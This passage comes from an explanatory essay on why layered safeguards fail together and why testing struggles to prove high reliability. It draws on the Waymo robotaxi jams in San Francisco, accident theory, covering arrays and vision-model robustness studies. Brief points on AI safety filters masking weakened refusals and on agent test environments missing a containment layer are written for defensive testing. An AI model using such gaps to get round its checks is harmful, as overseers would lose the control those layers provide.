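### Did it happen again in July 2026?

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Independence Day fireworks, and Waymo cars again blocked the streets. More than 30 of the cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Dozens stalled in the traffic afterwards and several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026).

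The trigger was different from December's. In a statement quoted by EVwire, Waymo blamed heavy traffic, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures. Neither this statement nor the published parts of the mayor's letter to the state government mention dark signals or a backlog of requests that day. The empty batteries were a new problem. A car with enough charge for an evening of normal trips may run out during hours in a traffic jam, and then it adds to the jam.

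In both events, something that affected a whole district stopped many cars in the same area, and the usual ways of removing them didn't work well. In his letter, Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency workers "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events. Without an investigation of what each car was waiting for, nobody can say whether the remote agents were overloaded again.

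There may also have been another power cut in July. An article by Blasting News describes a "recent" blackout and a pause in Waymo's service, and lists the December blackout separately as an earlier case. But its details, including the loss of power to nearly a third of the utility's customers and Koopman's comments, match the December reports, so the article seems to have combined two events. Waymo may have briefly paused its service in July, but the article is not good evidence that cars blocked the streets again for the same reason.

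By November, after its cars had got stuck on flooded streets, Waymo had announced a service pause before the next storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

### How safeguards combine into a failure

Safeguards can fail together when they depend on the same resource. The power cut created the need for help by darkening the signals, and it also weakened that help. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by LightSource said that the power cut had delayed some confirmations by affecting local connectivity, though in its later answers to the regulator Waymo mentioned only the volume of requests. The hotline was meant to be a separate route to Waymo's staff, but the company told the March hearing that the surge in requests had delayed answers there too. The last resort was for emergency workers to move the cars by hand, but the fire department received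 58% more calls than usual that day, including calls to free people from lifts.

The chat assistant from the first section could have the same weakness. If both of its filters run in one data centre, a fault there degrades both, and the human review queue may fill up at the same time because more conversations look risky. A diagram of the four layers would not show this dependence.

A fallback that is safe for one car can be unsafe for a fleet. Other drivers can go round a single car that waits at a junction for a minute, but seven cars waiting there can close it. KQED reported that Sam Gebler, head of the local firefighters' union, described a chain reaction in which one confused car at the head of a queue holds up all the cars behind it. Considering the fleet instead of the car moves what Stolte and colleagues call the system boundary. Stopping may be fail-safe for the car, but that doesn't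 establish that it is safe for the fleet, let alone for a city whose ambulances use the same streets.

The chat assistant's default, a fixed refusal, has a similar limit. If one filter call times out, one user sees a refusal and tries again. But if a data centre fails, every user in crisis sees that refusal within the same hour, and their retries add to the load.

One layer can also hide another's fault until conditions change. As long as the agents answered quickly, passengers and city officials could not see how much the cars depended on them. The hotline also had a hidden weakness. According to the SFMTA, city dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to it on 8 June 2025 without getting an effective response, and the problem was solved only after the mayor texted Waymo. The mayor was in effect an extra layer. His text dealt with the immediate problem, but six months later the hotline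 failed under a heavier load and he was texting again.

In the chat assistant, an output filter that catches nearly every harmful draft could hide that an update has weakened the model's own refusals. James Reason would call this weakness a latent condition. Users would discover it when the filter fell back to an older version. The team can find the problem earlier by recording what each layer lets through, not just what reaches users.

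Sometimes the hidden fault is a missing layer. In 2026, several AI developers reported that they had misconfigured test environments for AI agents, leaving the environments without a containment layer the developers had assumed was present. Many tests can run without revealing such a gap, because a missing barrier makes no difference until something tries to cross it. Testers can check for the barrier by trying to cross it themselves before the agent starts.

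Finally, testers rarely degrade several parts at once, partly because the combination seems too unlikely to matter. If three parts each run below normal for one hour in a hundred, and do so independently, all three will be degraded together for one hour in a million, or about one hour every 114 years. Like the multiplication of miss rates, this calculation is wrong when the problems are correlated, as when a single power cut degrades all three parts in the same minute.

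### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that two properties together make serious accidents inevitable in some systems. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily see. *Tight coupling* means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack to stop or improvise. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected it to have serious accidents sooner or later, however well people ran it. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

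His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, and then stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators reduced it because their instruments misled them into thinking the reactor had too much water. Part of the core melted. Some parts had broken, but the emergency cooling and the light both worked as designed.

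Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage such a system properly. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, whereas tight coupling requires strict central control, because there is no time for discussion. He believed an organisation could not have both.

Adding safeguards may not help, because each one adds parts and connections. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan's study of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces, describes a more alarming case. To prevent false alarms, the air force kept a bomber circling near its missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if contact with the base broke off, the crew could report whether an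 attack had destroyed it. In January 1968, the bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs on board. If it had hit the base and destroyed the radar, commanders might have lost both sources of information at once and taken this for an attack.

In a later article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan described three ways redundancy can backfire. An extra unit can cause a failure that disables the others. People may do their job less carefully because they expect someone else to catch a mistake. And managers who feel safer may run the system faster or harder, which uses up the added safety.

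Simple arithmetic shows when an extra layer does more harm than good. Suppose a plant faces one dangerous event a year, and each layer has an independent 10% chance of missing it and a 0.1% chance per year of causing an accident by itself. For probabilities this small, adding the two risks is accurate enough.

| Number of layers | All layers miss the event | A layer causes an accident | Total yearly risk |
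|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.41% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.501% |

The second and third layers are well worth having, but the fourth makes the plant slightly more dangerous. If the layers tended to miss the same problems, the later ones would be even less useful.

Part of Sagan's argument fits what happened in San Francisco. The human confirmation was an additional safety check, and waiting for it kept many cars at the junctions. Waymo and city officials also agreed at the March hearing that there was too much reliance on emergency workers to remove disabled cars, which resembles Sagan's point about leaving problems to somebody else. However, there is no evidence that Waymo expanded its fleet faster because it trusted its remote agents.

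Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more optimistic. They studied what became known as *high-reliability organisations*, which run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents, such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, orders normally follow rank, but when the pace rises, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. If this description is right, an organisation can switch between central control and improvisation, which Perrow thought impossible. Redundancy also works better there than Sagan's account suggests, because crew members train constantly, watch one another's work and report their own mistakes without fear of punishment.

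La Porte and Rochlin replied to Perrow and Sagan in 1994 that they had never claimed good organisation could rule out accidents, and had instead described how some organisations have so few. This narrows the disagreement, but accident records can't easily settle the rest, because Perrow's supporters can attribute a long safe period to luck and his opponents can attribute an accident to poor organisation. The near misses Sagan documented are useful because they show how close a system with a good record has come to disaster, though someone still has to judge whether luck or a working safeguard prevented it each time.

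Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that both sides had confused reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. If the specification is wrong or incomplete, every part can be reliable and the system can still be dangerous. The Waymo cars that waited for an answer met their specification, and so did the agents who worked through the queue. The system lacked a requirement for the fleet as a whole, such as a limit on how many cars may wait in one district.

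The power cut was foreseeable. Waymo called it a "novel challenge", but the SFMTA replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen and that companies should plan for them. Perrow thought that most accidents have ordinary, foreseeable causes, and the queue looks more like one of these than like what he called a normal accident. A rehearsal with several hundred simulated requests would probably have exposed it. The SFMTA wants companies to hold such exercises with the emergency services, first around a table and then, where needed, on the road, and to revise their plans whenever their fleets grow.

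## Why can't every combination be tested, and can fewer tests stand in for all?

Exposing San Francisco's queue in advance would have taken a test of one particular combination, a large fleet and many dark signals, and somebody had to think of it first. A team that tested every combination would not need such foresight. For the chat assistant, that would mean one test for each way of setting the ten factors in its table:

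20 × 10 × 4 × 3⁴ × 2³ = 518,400

At one test per second, a computer would finish in exactly six days. If an expert needs two minutes to judge each answer, the judging would take 17,280 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. The team would have to start again after the next model update.

Even this count is far too low. The assistant's answers vary, so each combination needs several runs, and ten runs of each would make more than five million runs. Order matters too, and if a user mentions six facts one at a time, they can come in 720 different orders. Factors that nobody listed also multiply the number of combinations. A single yes-or-no factor, such as whether the message includes a photograph, doubles that number, and ten such factors would raise it above 530 million, before any repeated runs.

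Faster computers help little against this kind of growth. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values. A computer running a million tests per second would need about three million years to try all 10²⁰ combinations.

### Covering arrays

A tester needs far fewer tests if each failure depends on only a few factors. Every test of the assistant sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 pairs of values and 120 triples. A *covering array* is a compact set of tests that includes every possible combination of values for every group of *t* factors at least once. When *t* = 2, testers call the method pairwise testing.

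Take the last three factors in the assistant's table, and write 0 for a layer that runs normally and 1 for one that is degraded. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to contain every pair of values:

| Test | Input filter | Output filter | Review queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In any two columns, 00, 01, 10 and 11 each appear once. If the assistant fails whenever the output filter and the review queue are both degraded, test 2 reveals it. But the tests miss a failure that occurs only when all three layers are degraded, because they don't include 111. A single data-centre fault could degrade all three at once.

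A test suite's *t-way coverage* is the share of all possible value combinations of any *t* factors that appear in at least one test. The four tests above have full two-way coverage but only 50% three-way coverage, because they contain four of the eight triples. Testers can also calculate the coverage of a suite they wrote without a covering array to find its gaps.

To cover every combination of values for any *t* factors, a covering array needs at least as many tests as the product of the *t* largest numbers of values per factor. The assistant's 20 languages and 10 subjects form 200 pairs, and each test contains only one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 200 tests. Covering all triples takes at least 800, because each of those 200 pairs must appear with each of the four framings. Covering groups of four factors takes at least 2,400 tests, and covering groups of six takes at least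 21,600, about 4% of all combinations.

The actual number is often higher. In *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing* (2016), Rick Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives array sizes for part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. That part has 12 factors and 460,800 combinations, so it is nearly as large as the assistant's table.

| Groups covered | Lower bound | Tests generated |
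|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 100 | 100 |
| Triples | 400 | 400 |
| Groups of four | 1,200 | 1,363 |
| Groups of five | 3,600 | 4,226 |
| Groups of six | 7,200 | 10,941 |

For *n* factors with *v* values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any *t* factors grows in proportion to *vᵗ* log *n*. It therefore rises slowly as factors are added but quickly as *t* increases. A system with 34 on/off switches has 17 billion possible settings, yet 33 tests cover every combination for any three switches, and 85 cover every combination for any four. Partial coverage takes even fewer tests. For 30 on/off factors, 18 tests cover about 95% of the three-way combinations, and the remaining 5% take another 15.

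Using fewer values also reduces the number of tests. If the assistant's testers sorted its twenty languages into four groups and used one language from each, the minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of values would fall from 200 to 40. Testers call such groups *equivalence classes*, and they assume that a system that behaves correctly for one member does so for the others. This assumption is often reasonable for numbers, such as all altitudes between 500 and 1,000 metres, but it is doubtful for languages, and testers couldn't tell from the smaller suite whether it was wrong.

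### The interaction rule

All this is useful only if failures depend on few factors. Pairwise testing was already popular when NIST began investigating this in 1999, but according to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), nobody had studied how many factors real failures involve. The NIST researchers read failure reports and counted the conditions each failure needed. One medical device, described in Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its total flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. This is a two-factor failure because neither condition was enough alone.

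The table shows the share of failures that involved at most the given number of factors.

| Software | Reports | One | Two | Three | Most in any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 | 65% | 97% | – | 4 |
| Mozilla web browser | 194 | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |
| Apache web server | 171 | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| NASA scientific database | 329 | 67% | 93% | 98% | no more than 6 |

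Kuhn and Reilly (2002) reported the browser and server figures in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*. Later data on other software, including the MySQL database, look similar, and NIST has not seen a failure involving more than six factors. It calls this pattern the *interaction rule*: most failures involve one or two factors, progressively fewer involve three or more, and the maximum number of factors is small.

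So pairwise testing isn't enough for critical software. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* warns that it may miss 10% to 40% of the bugs, or even more. The share also varies within a single system. Kuhn and Reilly cite a study of the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, in which testing all pairs found 88% of the bugs in one category but only half of those in the software's interface to the engine.

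The rule has a plausible explanation. Programs decide what to do next by checking conditions, and a faulty instruction causes harm only when the conditions that lead to it are true. Kuhn presents a count of 7,685 such checks in avionics software, few of which involved many variables at once, and their distribution resembled that of faults in untested software. Testing and use then remove the simple faults first, so those that remain tend to involve more factors.

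Even so, some serious failures needed only one condition. Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight because its horizontal velocity, which was higher than Ariane 4's, caused a number conversion to fail. The warship USS Yorktown was disabled after someone entered a zero in a database field and a program tried to divide by it.

NIST also compared covering arrays directly with exhaustive testing. It had 36,626 tests that covered every combination of the chosen values for a standard governing how programs interact with the objects on a web page.

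| Groups covered | Tests | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 702 | 27 |
| Triples | 1,342 | 27 |
| Groups of four | 1,818 | 72 |

According to Kuhn, the array for groups of four found every failure that the full set had found, with less than 5% of the tests. The comparison would be more convincing if every test had a recorded result, but only 509 of the array's 1,818 tests are listed as passed or failed. Going from pairs to triples nearly doubled the number of tests and exposed no new failures, so a tester might well have stopped there and missed the failures that groups of four revealed.

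Covering arrays have worked well in practice too. In one trial, students at the University of Texas at Dallas tested four software packages for a subway control system. Their 296 tests found 22 bugs, compared with seven for the company's 438 tests, but missed one that the company had found. The advantage over random testing can be smaller. In a simulated computer network, 752 tests covering all groups of four found 14 settings that made the network lock up, while the same number of random tests found between 10 and 13 on average.

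### How far the rule can be trusted

If every failure in a program involves at most *t* of the listed factors, and a failure always occurs when its conditions are met, then covering all groups of *t* factors is as good as testing everything. But nobody knows *t* in advance, as Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge. The limit of six comes from observing past failures of conventional software, and a failure that needs seven or more conditions is mathematically possible.

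The observations may also be biased. A failure that needs eight conditions is rare and hard to reproduce, so a database is less likely to contain a full description of it. Of the 342 medical device recalls that NIST examined, 233 contained too little information to count the conditions, and these may include the most complicated cases. Kuhn and Reilly say that testers of the browser and the server may have found the easier bugs. They also say that server reports often listed a whole set of configuration settings, some of which may have been irrelevant, so the counts for the server may be too high.

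The published percentages for the browser and server seem to rest on fewer than 194 and 171 reports. Some reports could not be classified, and the percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of those totals. Kuhn calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, his summary of the early studies.

A stronger objection is that an array covers only the factors and values the tester lists. To find the fault in the medical device, a tester had to include an altitude of zero. An array with altitudes of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 metres would have had full coverage and still missed the fault. An array for a single Waymo car could include every combination of values for any six factors and still miss the queue for remote agents, which only a whole fleet can fill.

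An ordinary covering array also does not account for the order of events. Kuhn and colleagues cite the Mars Pathfinder mission, where a complex series of events made critical processes block one another. A variant of the method covers order. Six devices can be connected in 720 orders, but ten tests are enough to include every order of any three of them. These tests connect each device only once, whereas someone talking to a chat assistant can return to the same subject many times.

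A covering array provides situations to test, but not the correct responses to them. Kuhn calls creating test data "the easy part". For conventional software, he lists several kinds of test oracle, which are ways to judge whether a result is correct. Testers can check only whether the program crashes, which is easy but of limited value. They can add checks to the code, such as one that the balance after a withdrawal equals the old balance minus the amount. Or they can build a mathematical model of the whole system and compute the correct result for each test, which is expensive.

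None of these can determine whether the assistant gave good advice to a user in crisis. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) argues that traditional testing relies on predictable behaviour and well-defined oracles, and that machine learning systems have neither. If another model judges the assistant's answers and is wrong in one case out of a hundred, about eight verdicts in a suite of 800 tests will be wrong, which may be more than the number of real failures.

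### Does the rule apply to learned systems?

Part of the assistant is conventional software that determines when a filter has timed out, when to send the fixed refusal and which conversations go to the review queue. The interaction rule probably holds for this code about as well as it does for a web server. But the language model and its filters learned their behaviour from data, and they contain no written conditions like those Kuhn counted in avionics software.

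Covering arrays also provide a weaker guarantee for learned systems. In a conventional program, a fault that depends on two values usually shows up whenever the values occur together, so one test with that pair is enough. In a language model, the pair may only make a failure more likely. If the assistant mishandles 5% of messages that are in Swahili and framed as fiction, a single test of this pair has a 95% chance of passing.

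Testers have nevertheless begun to use the method on learned systems, including large language models, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026). The paper cites evidence that testing all pairs reveals over 70% of faults and testing all triples about 90%, but this evidence comes from the studies of conventional software.

Testing directly whether fewer tests can stand in for all requires a space small enough to try every combination. Wan and Wang (2026) built such a space in *M3-Test* for models that answer questions about pictures. They altered the picture in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and the question in another five (typing errors, neighbouring keys, characters confused as in scanned text, spacing and punctuation, and capital letters). Each alteration had four strengths, giving 20 versions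 of each picture, 20 of each question and 400 combinations of the two. They ran all of these, together with the unaltered original and the 40 single alterations, on 1,500 questions and four models, which produced about 2.6 million answers. Because they had results for every combination, they could check what any smaller set of tests would have missed.

In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the picture was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained a few confused characters. With both changes together, it answered "Brown". The model passed all 25 tests of the same question that combined two alterations at maximum strength, so a tester who tried only the most severe conditions would have missed this failure.

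Such cases were common for the two Qwen models, which were the most accurate of the four:

| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed the original and all 40 single tests | 540 | 658 |
| Of these, failed at least one joint test | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| Failed elsewhere after passing the 25 maximum-strength tests | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| Failed elsewhere after passing the 100 equal-strength tests | 8.1% | 7.1% |

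The last two rows give shares of the questions that had passed the additional tests.

Yet only about 0.5% of the individual joint tests failed. Qwen2.5-VL's failures were concentrated on 155 of its 540 questions (29%), with about seven failures each. If they had been scattered at random, they would have hit about 87% of the questions. Some questions are more fragile than others, much as some inputs are harder for every program in Eckhardt and Lee's model. An average failure rate doesn't show which questions are the fragile ones.

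Wan and Wang also measured how well covering arrays find the fragile questions. They described each joint condition by four factors: the kind of picture alteration, its strength, the kind of question alteration and its strength. Since there are five kinds of picture alteration and five of question alteration, the minimum for covering all pairs is 25 tests. The table compares 64 arrays of this size with other ways of choosing 25 joint tests for each question.

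| How the 25 tests were chosen | Fragile questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Fragile questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Conditions under which other models failed most | 80% | 80% |

Full pairwise coverage thus missed more than 40% of the fragile questions. It was better than chance, but worse than trying the strongest alterations first. The best method used knowledge of where similar models had failed. Its figures exclude the model runs needed to obtain that knowledge, at least 327,000 for each set of comparisons, so the method is useful mainly when a developer already has the results for earlier models.

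The study also shows that the interaction rule is ambiguous. With four factors, covering all pairs takes 25 tests. If the tester instead treats the altered picture as one factor with 20 values and the altered question as another, covering all pairs means testing all 400 combinations. The models and their failures are the same either way, but the number of factors involved in a failure changes. The limit of six therefore has no fixed meaning until someone decides what counts as a factor. In conventional software, the program's inputs and settings usually suggest an answer, but a picture or a conversation can be divided into factors in many ways.

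The failures seem to be real. When Wan and Wang reran the Qwen models' failed joint tests, about 90% failed again, compared with less than 1% of a matched group that had passed. They also reviewed 71 of the least certain failures, where a single wrong verdict could have made a question look fragile, and judged 57 valid. The exact percentages are less general because the models were small (at most eight billion parameters) and the tests measured correct answers to everyday questions, not harm. A larger model might have fewer fragile questions, and testing more alterations might reveal more of them.

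### Predicting the tests that nobody ran

Covering arrays rely on the assumption that combinations of many factors seldom cause failures of their own. Another approach is to estimate the effects of those combinations. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, ran tests with one or two disturbances and used the results to predict what happens with three or four.

Suppose three disturbances, such as blur, a change of contrast and a change of scale, each have six levels, from 0 (absent) to 5 (severe). There are 6³ = 216 combinations: one with no disturbance, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three. Each combination gets a robustness score, the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly.

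If the disturbances acted independently, multiplying their separate scores would predict their combined score. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for example, would give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for all three together. As with the miss rates of safety layers, the product is wrong if the effects are related. The researchers therefore trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, on the results of the 91 combinations with at most two disturbances, and used it to predict the results of the other 125.

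They tried this on five tasks, including recognising traffic signs, detecting objects in driving scenes and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They also ran every combination to check the predictions. They report an overall error below 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer model runs. Most of the saving comes from skipping the combinations of three, and the rest from ending a test early once its score has settled.

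The predictions were less reliable in the region that mattered most, where all three disturbances had at least level 3. The error there reached 10.9 percentage points on one task, and none of the training tests came from this region. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their method can go wrong when an effect appears only with three or more disturbances. The fault in the assistant that appears only when all three layers are degraded is such an effect, and every test with one or two degraded layers would miss it. Running a modest number of tests with three disturbances improved the predictions for four, and the researchers recommend this to anyone who suspects such effects.

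A robustness score is also an average over many inputs, and an average can be accurate without showing which requests will fail. In Wan and Wang's data, Qwen2.5-VL answered 69.4% of the questions correctly with one alteration and 67.3% with two. Even an exact prediction of that small drop would not have shown that more than a quarter of the questions that passed every single-alteration test would fail under some combination. The average may be all a developer needs for blurred holiday pictures, but it is not enough in a sensitive scenario, where the harm depends on how the assistant answers the particular person asking.

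## What does a clean test record prove?

A covering array includes rare combinations as often as common ones, so its results don't show how often the system will fail in use. To estimate that, a tester needs random tests drawn from the *operating profile*, which describes how often each kind of situation occurs in practice. If 30% of the chat assistant's users ask about medicines, about 30% of the tests should be about medicines. Suppose the assistant passes every test.

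### Three divided by the number of tests

Let *p* be the probability that the system fails in a randomly chosen situation. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A bad system can be lucky, so the tester asks how large *p* could be before a clean record would have been very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means 5%, then:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

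*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When the failure rate *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so after *n* clean tests the tester can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*. A thousand clean tests give a bound of 0.3%, and ten thousand give 0.03%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure among the *n* tests raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/*n*.

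The 95% describes the method. If the true failure rate were 3/*n* or higher, at most 5% of such test series would come out clean. The probability that this particular system's failure rate is below 3/*n* also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

The bound assumes that the system stays the same after the tests and that the oracle recognises every failure. If the oracle recognises only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The bound also applies only to the population the tests came from. If one conversation in a thousand involves a user in crisis, 10,000 random tests will include about ten such conversations. Ten clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% among them, so a tester worried about users in crisis has to sample them separately.

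### A billion hours without a catastrophe

For a machine that runs continuously, the same calculation uses hours. If the machine fails at a constant rate *λ* per hour, it survives *t* hours with probability e^(−*λt*). After *t* hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that *λ* is below about 3/*t*.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss what was probably the most frequently quoted target of this kind, which is that civil airliners should have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Meeting this target still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and the system in question is one of many on board. To confirm the target by testing, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one unit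 and 340 years for a thousand units running side by side.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the classic argument that nobody can measure such reliability by testing. Their example target is ten times stricter, at a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. A unit that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and safety-critical systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

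Faster testing helps only some systems. If a program receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 16 months. But a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs per second, so testing it at that speed saves no time. Checking that an output is correct can also take longer than producing it.

Testers normally repair the faults they find, and a *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if such trends continued until the programs met the target, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

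Testing usually finds frequent faults first, so the ones that remain tend to be rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults, so a tester has to run the program for a long time again to be confident that a repair has not made things worse. For a safety-critical system, the harm from a bad repair has no obvious upper limit.

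### Why redundant versions don't shorten the test

Combining several moderately reliable programs might support a very strong reliability claim with a feasible amount of testing, provided the programs fail independently. Suppose an N-version system takes a majority vote among three versions, each of which has a probability *p* of one in a million of failing on any execution. The system fails when at least two versions fail together. If their failures are independent, this has a probability of about 3*p*², or three in a trillion per execution. At one execution per second, the system would fail about once in 93 million hours. Each version's own failure rate is high enough to measure by testing.

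The case for voting among separately written programs depends entirely on the assumption that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without this assumption, the chance of a failure in any given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Knight and Leveson had already found that such programs fail together more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that any joint failure of two versions defeats the vote, so the system can't be more reliable than the pair that fails together most often. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers must show that each pair fails together less often than that, which requires the testing they were trying to avoid.

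A long clean record can even make matters worse if testers take it as proof that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the system suffers a joint failure once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failures. Testers who then assumed independence would calculate a rate of three joint failures in 10 billion hours, which is too low by a factor of more than 300.

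Knight and Leveson could detect joint failures because their programs failed often enough, on about 0.07% of inputs on average. This kind of experiment can refute independence for ordinary programs, but it cannot confirm independence for extremely reliable ones because there would be no failures to observe. The same limit applies to the chat assistant's four layers if their joint miss rate is supposed to be one in a billion.

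### What earlier evidence adds

Nobody judges a system by its tests alone, since engineers also know who built it and how. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier beliefs with new observations, to work out how much this knowledge helps. They started with an observer who treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand. Once this observer has seen *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of *t* more such hours is:

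*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of getting through the next ten hours without one is 99%. It falls to 50% for the next thousand hours and 0.1% for the next million. For a 50% chance of another billion failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion.

They admit that such ignorance is unrealistic, so they also consider an observer with an opinion. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours, and the test lasts a thousand. In their worked example, an observer who concludes from the test that the system meets the requirement must have already given it a 46% chance of running for a million hours. The test raised that figure only from 46% to 50%, so the observer had nearly all of that confidence before the test began.

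One possible basis for such a strong prior belief is the developer's track record. If a method has succeeded in *n* projects out of *n*, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected probability of success in the next project is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the new product misses its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that somebody established that all ten earlier products were ultra-reliable and that the new project resembles the old ones. There is no accepted measure of similarity between software projects.

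A good track record and a long clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the improvement is far too small to meet the strictest targets.

Aviation regulators dealt with the gap by not assigning software a failure probability. The industry's guidance said that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, and it asked for good practice and documentation instead. British nuclear guidelines allowed a figure but limited it. Designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, and any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 random demands without a failure are enough to confirm a rate of one in 10,000, a test that is feasible for many systems.

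In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers thought that their basic message still held. Computers had become fast and cheap enough to simulate very long tests, so the number of tests was less often the obstacle, and other doubts mattered more, such as whether the simulator and the oracle were trustworthy. A billion simulated hours prove little if the simulator leaves out the condition that causes the failure. Some targets had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B power station twenty years earlier.

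They also corrected other writers who had credited them with a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which nobody can validate software. They had proposed no such limit and called the idea that one limit fits all systems "absurd". The reliability a developer can support depends on the system and the available evidence, so it differs between a nuclear protection system of a few lines of code and an air traffic control network.

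They would have changed the 1993 paper mainly by saying more about confidence. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) likewise starts from the premise that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a shutdown system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, but has no idea how often it fails if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, it would fail on every demand, so the overall probability of failure could be about 1%. That is about a hundred times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the expert's 1% doubt.

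Careful design and proof are meant to eliminate faults altogether, so in Littlewood and Strigini's view they are evidence for a "probability of perfection" and only weak evidence of any particular failure rate. This can be very useful for a system with a long life, because a program with a 99% chance of containing no faults has at least a 99% chance of never failing because of one, however long it runs. A program known only to have a failure rate below one per million hours may well fail within a million hours. Perfection is at least conceivable for a small shutdown program, but nobody could plausibly claim it for the chat assistant's language model, so the argument applies only to the simple parts of the system.

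### A rare combination at a billion conversations a day

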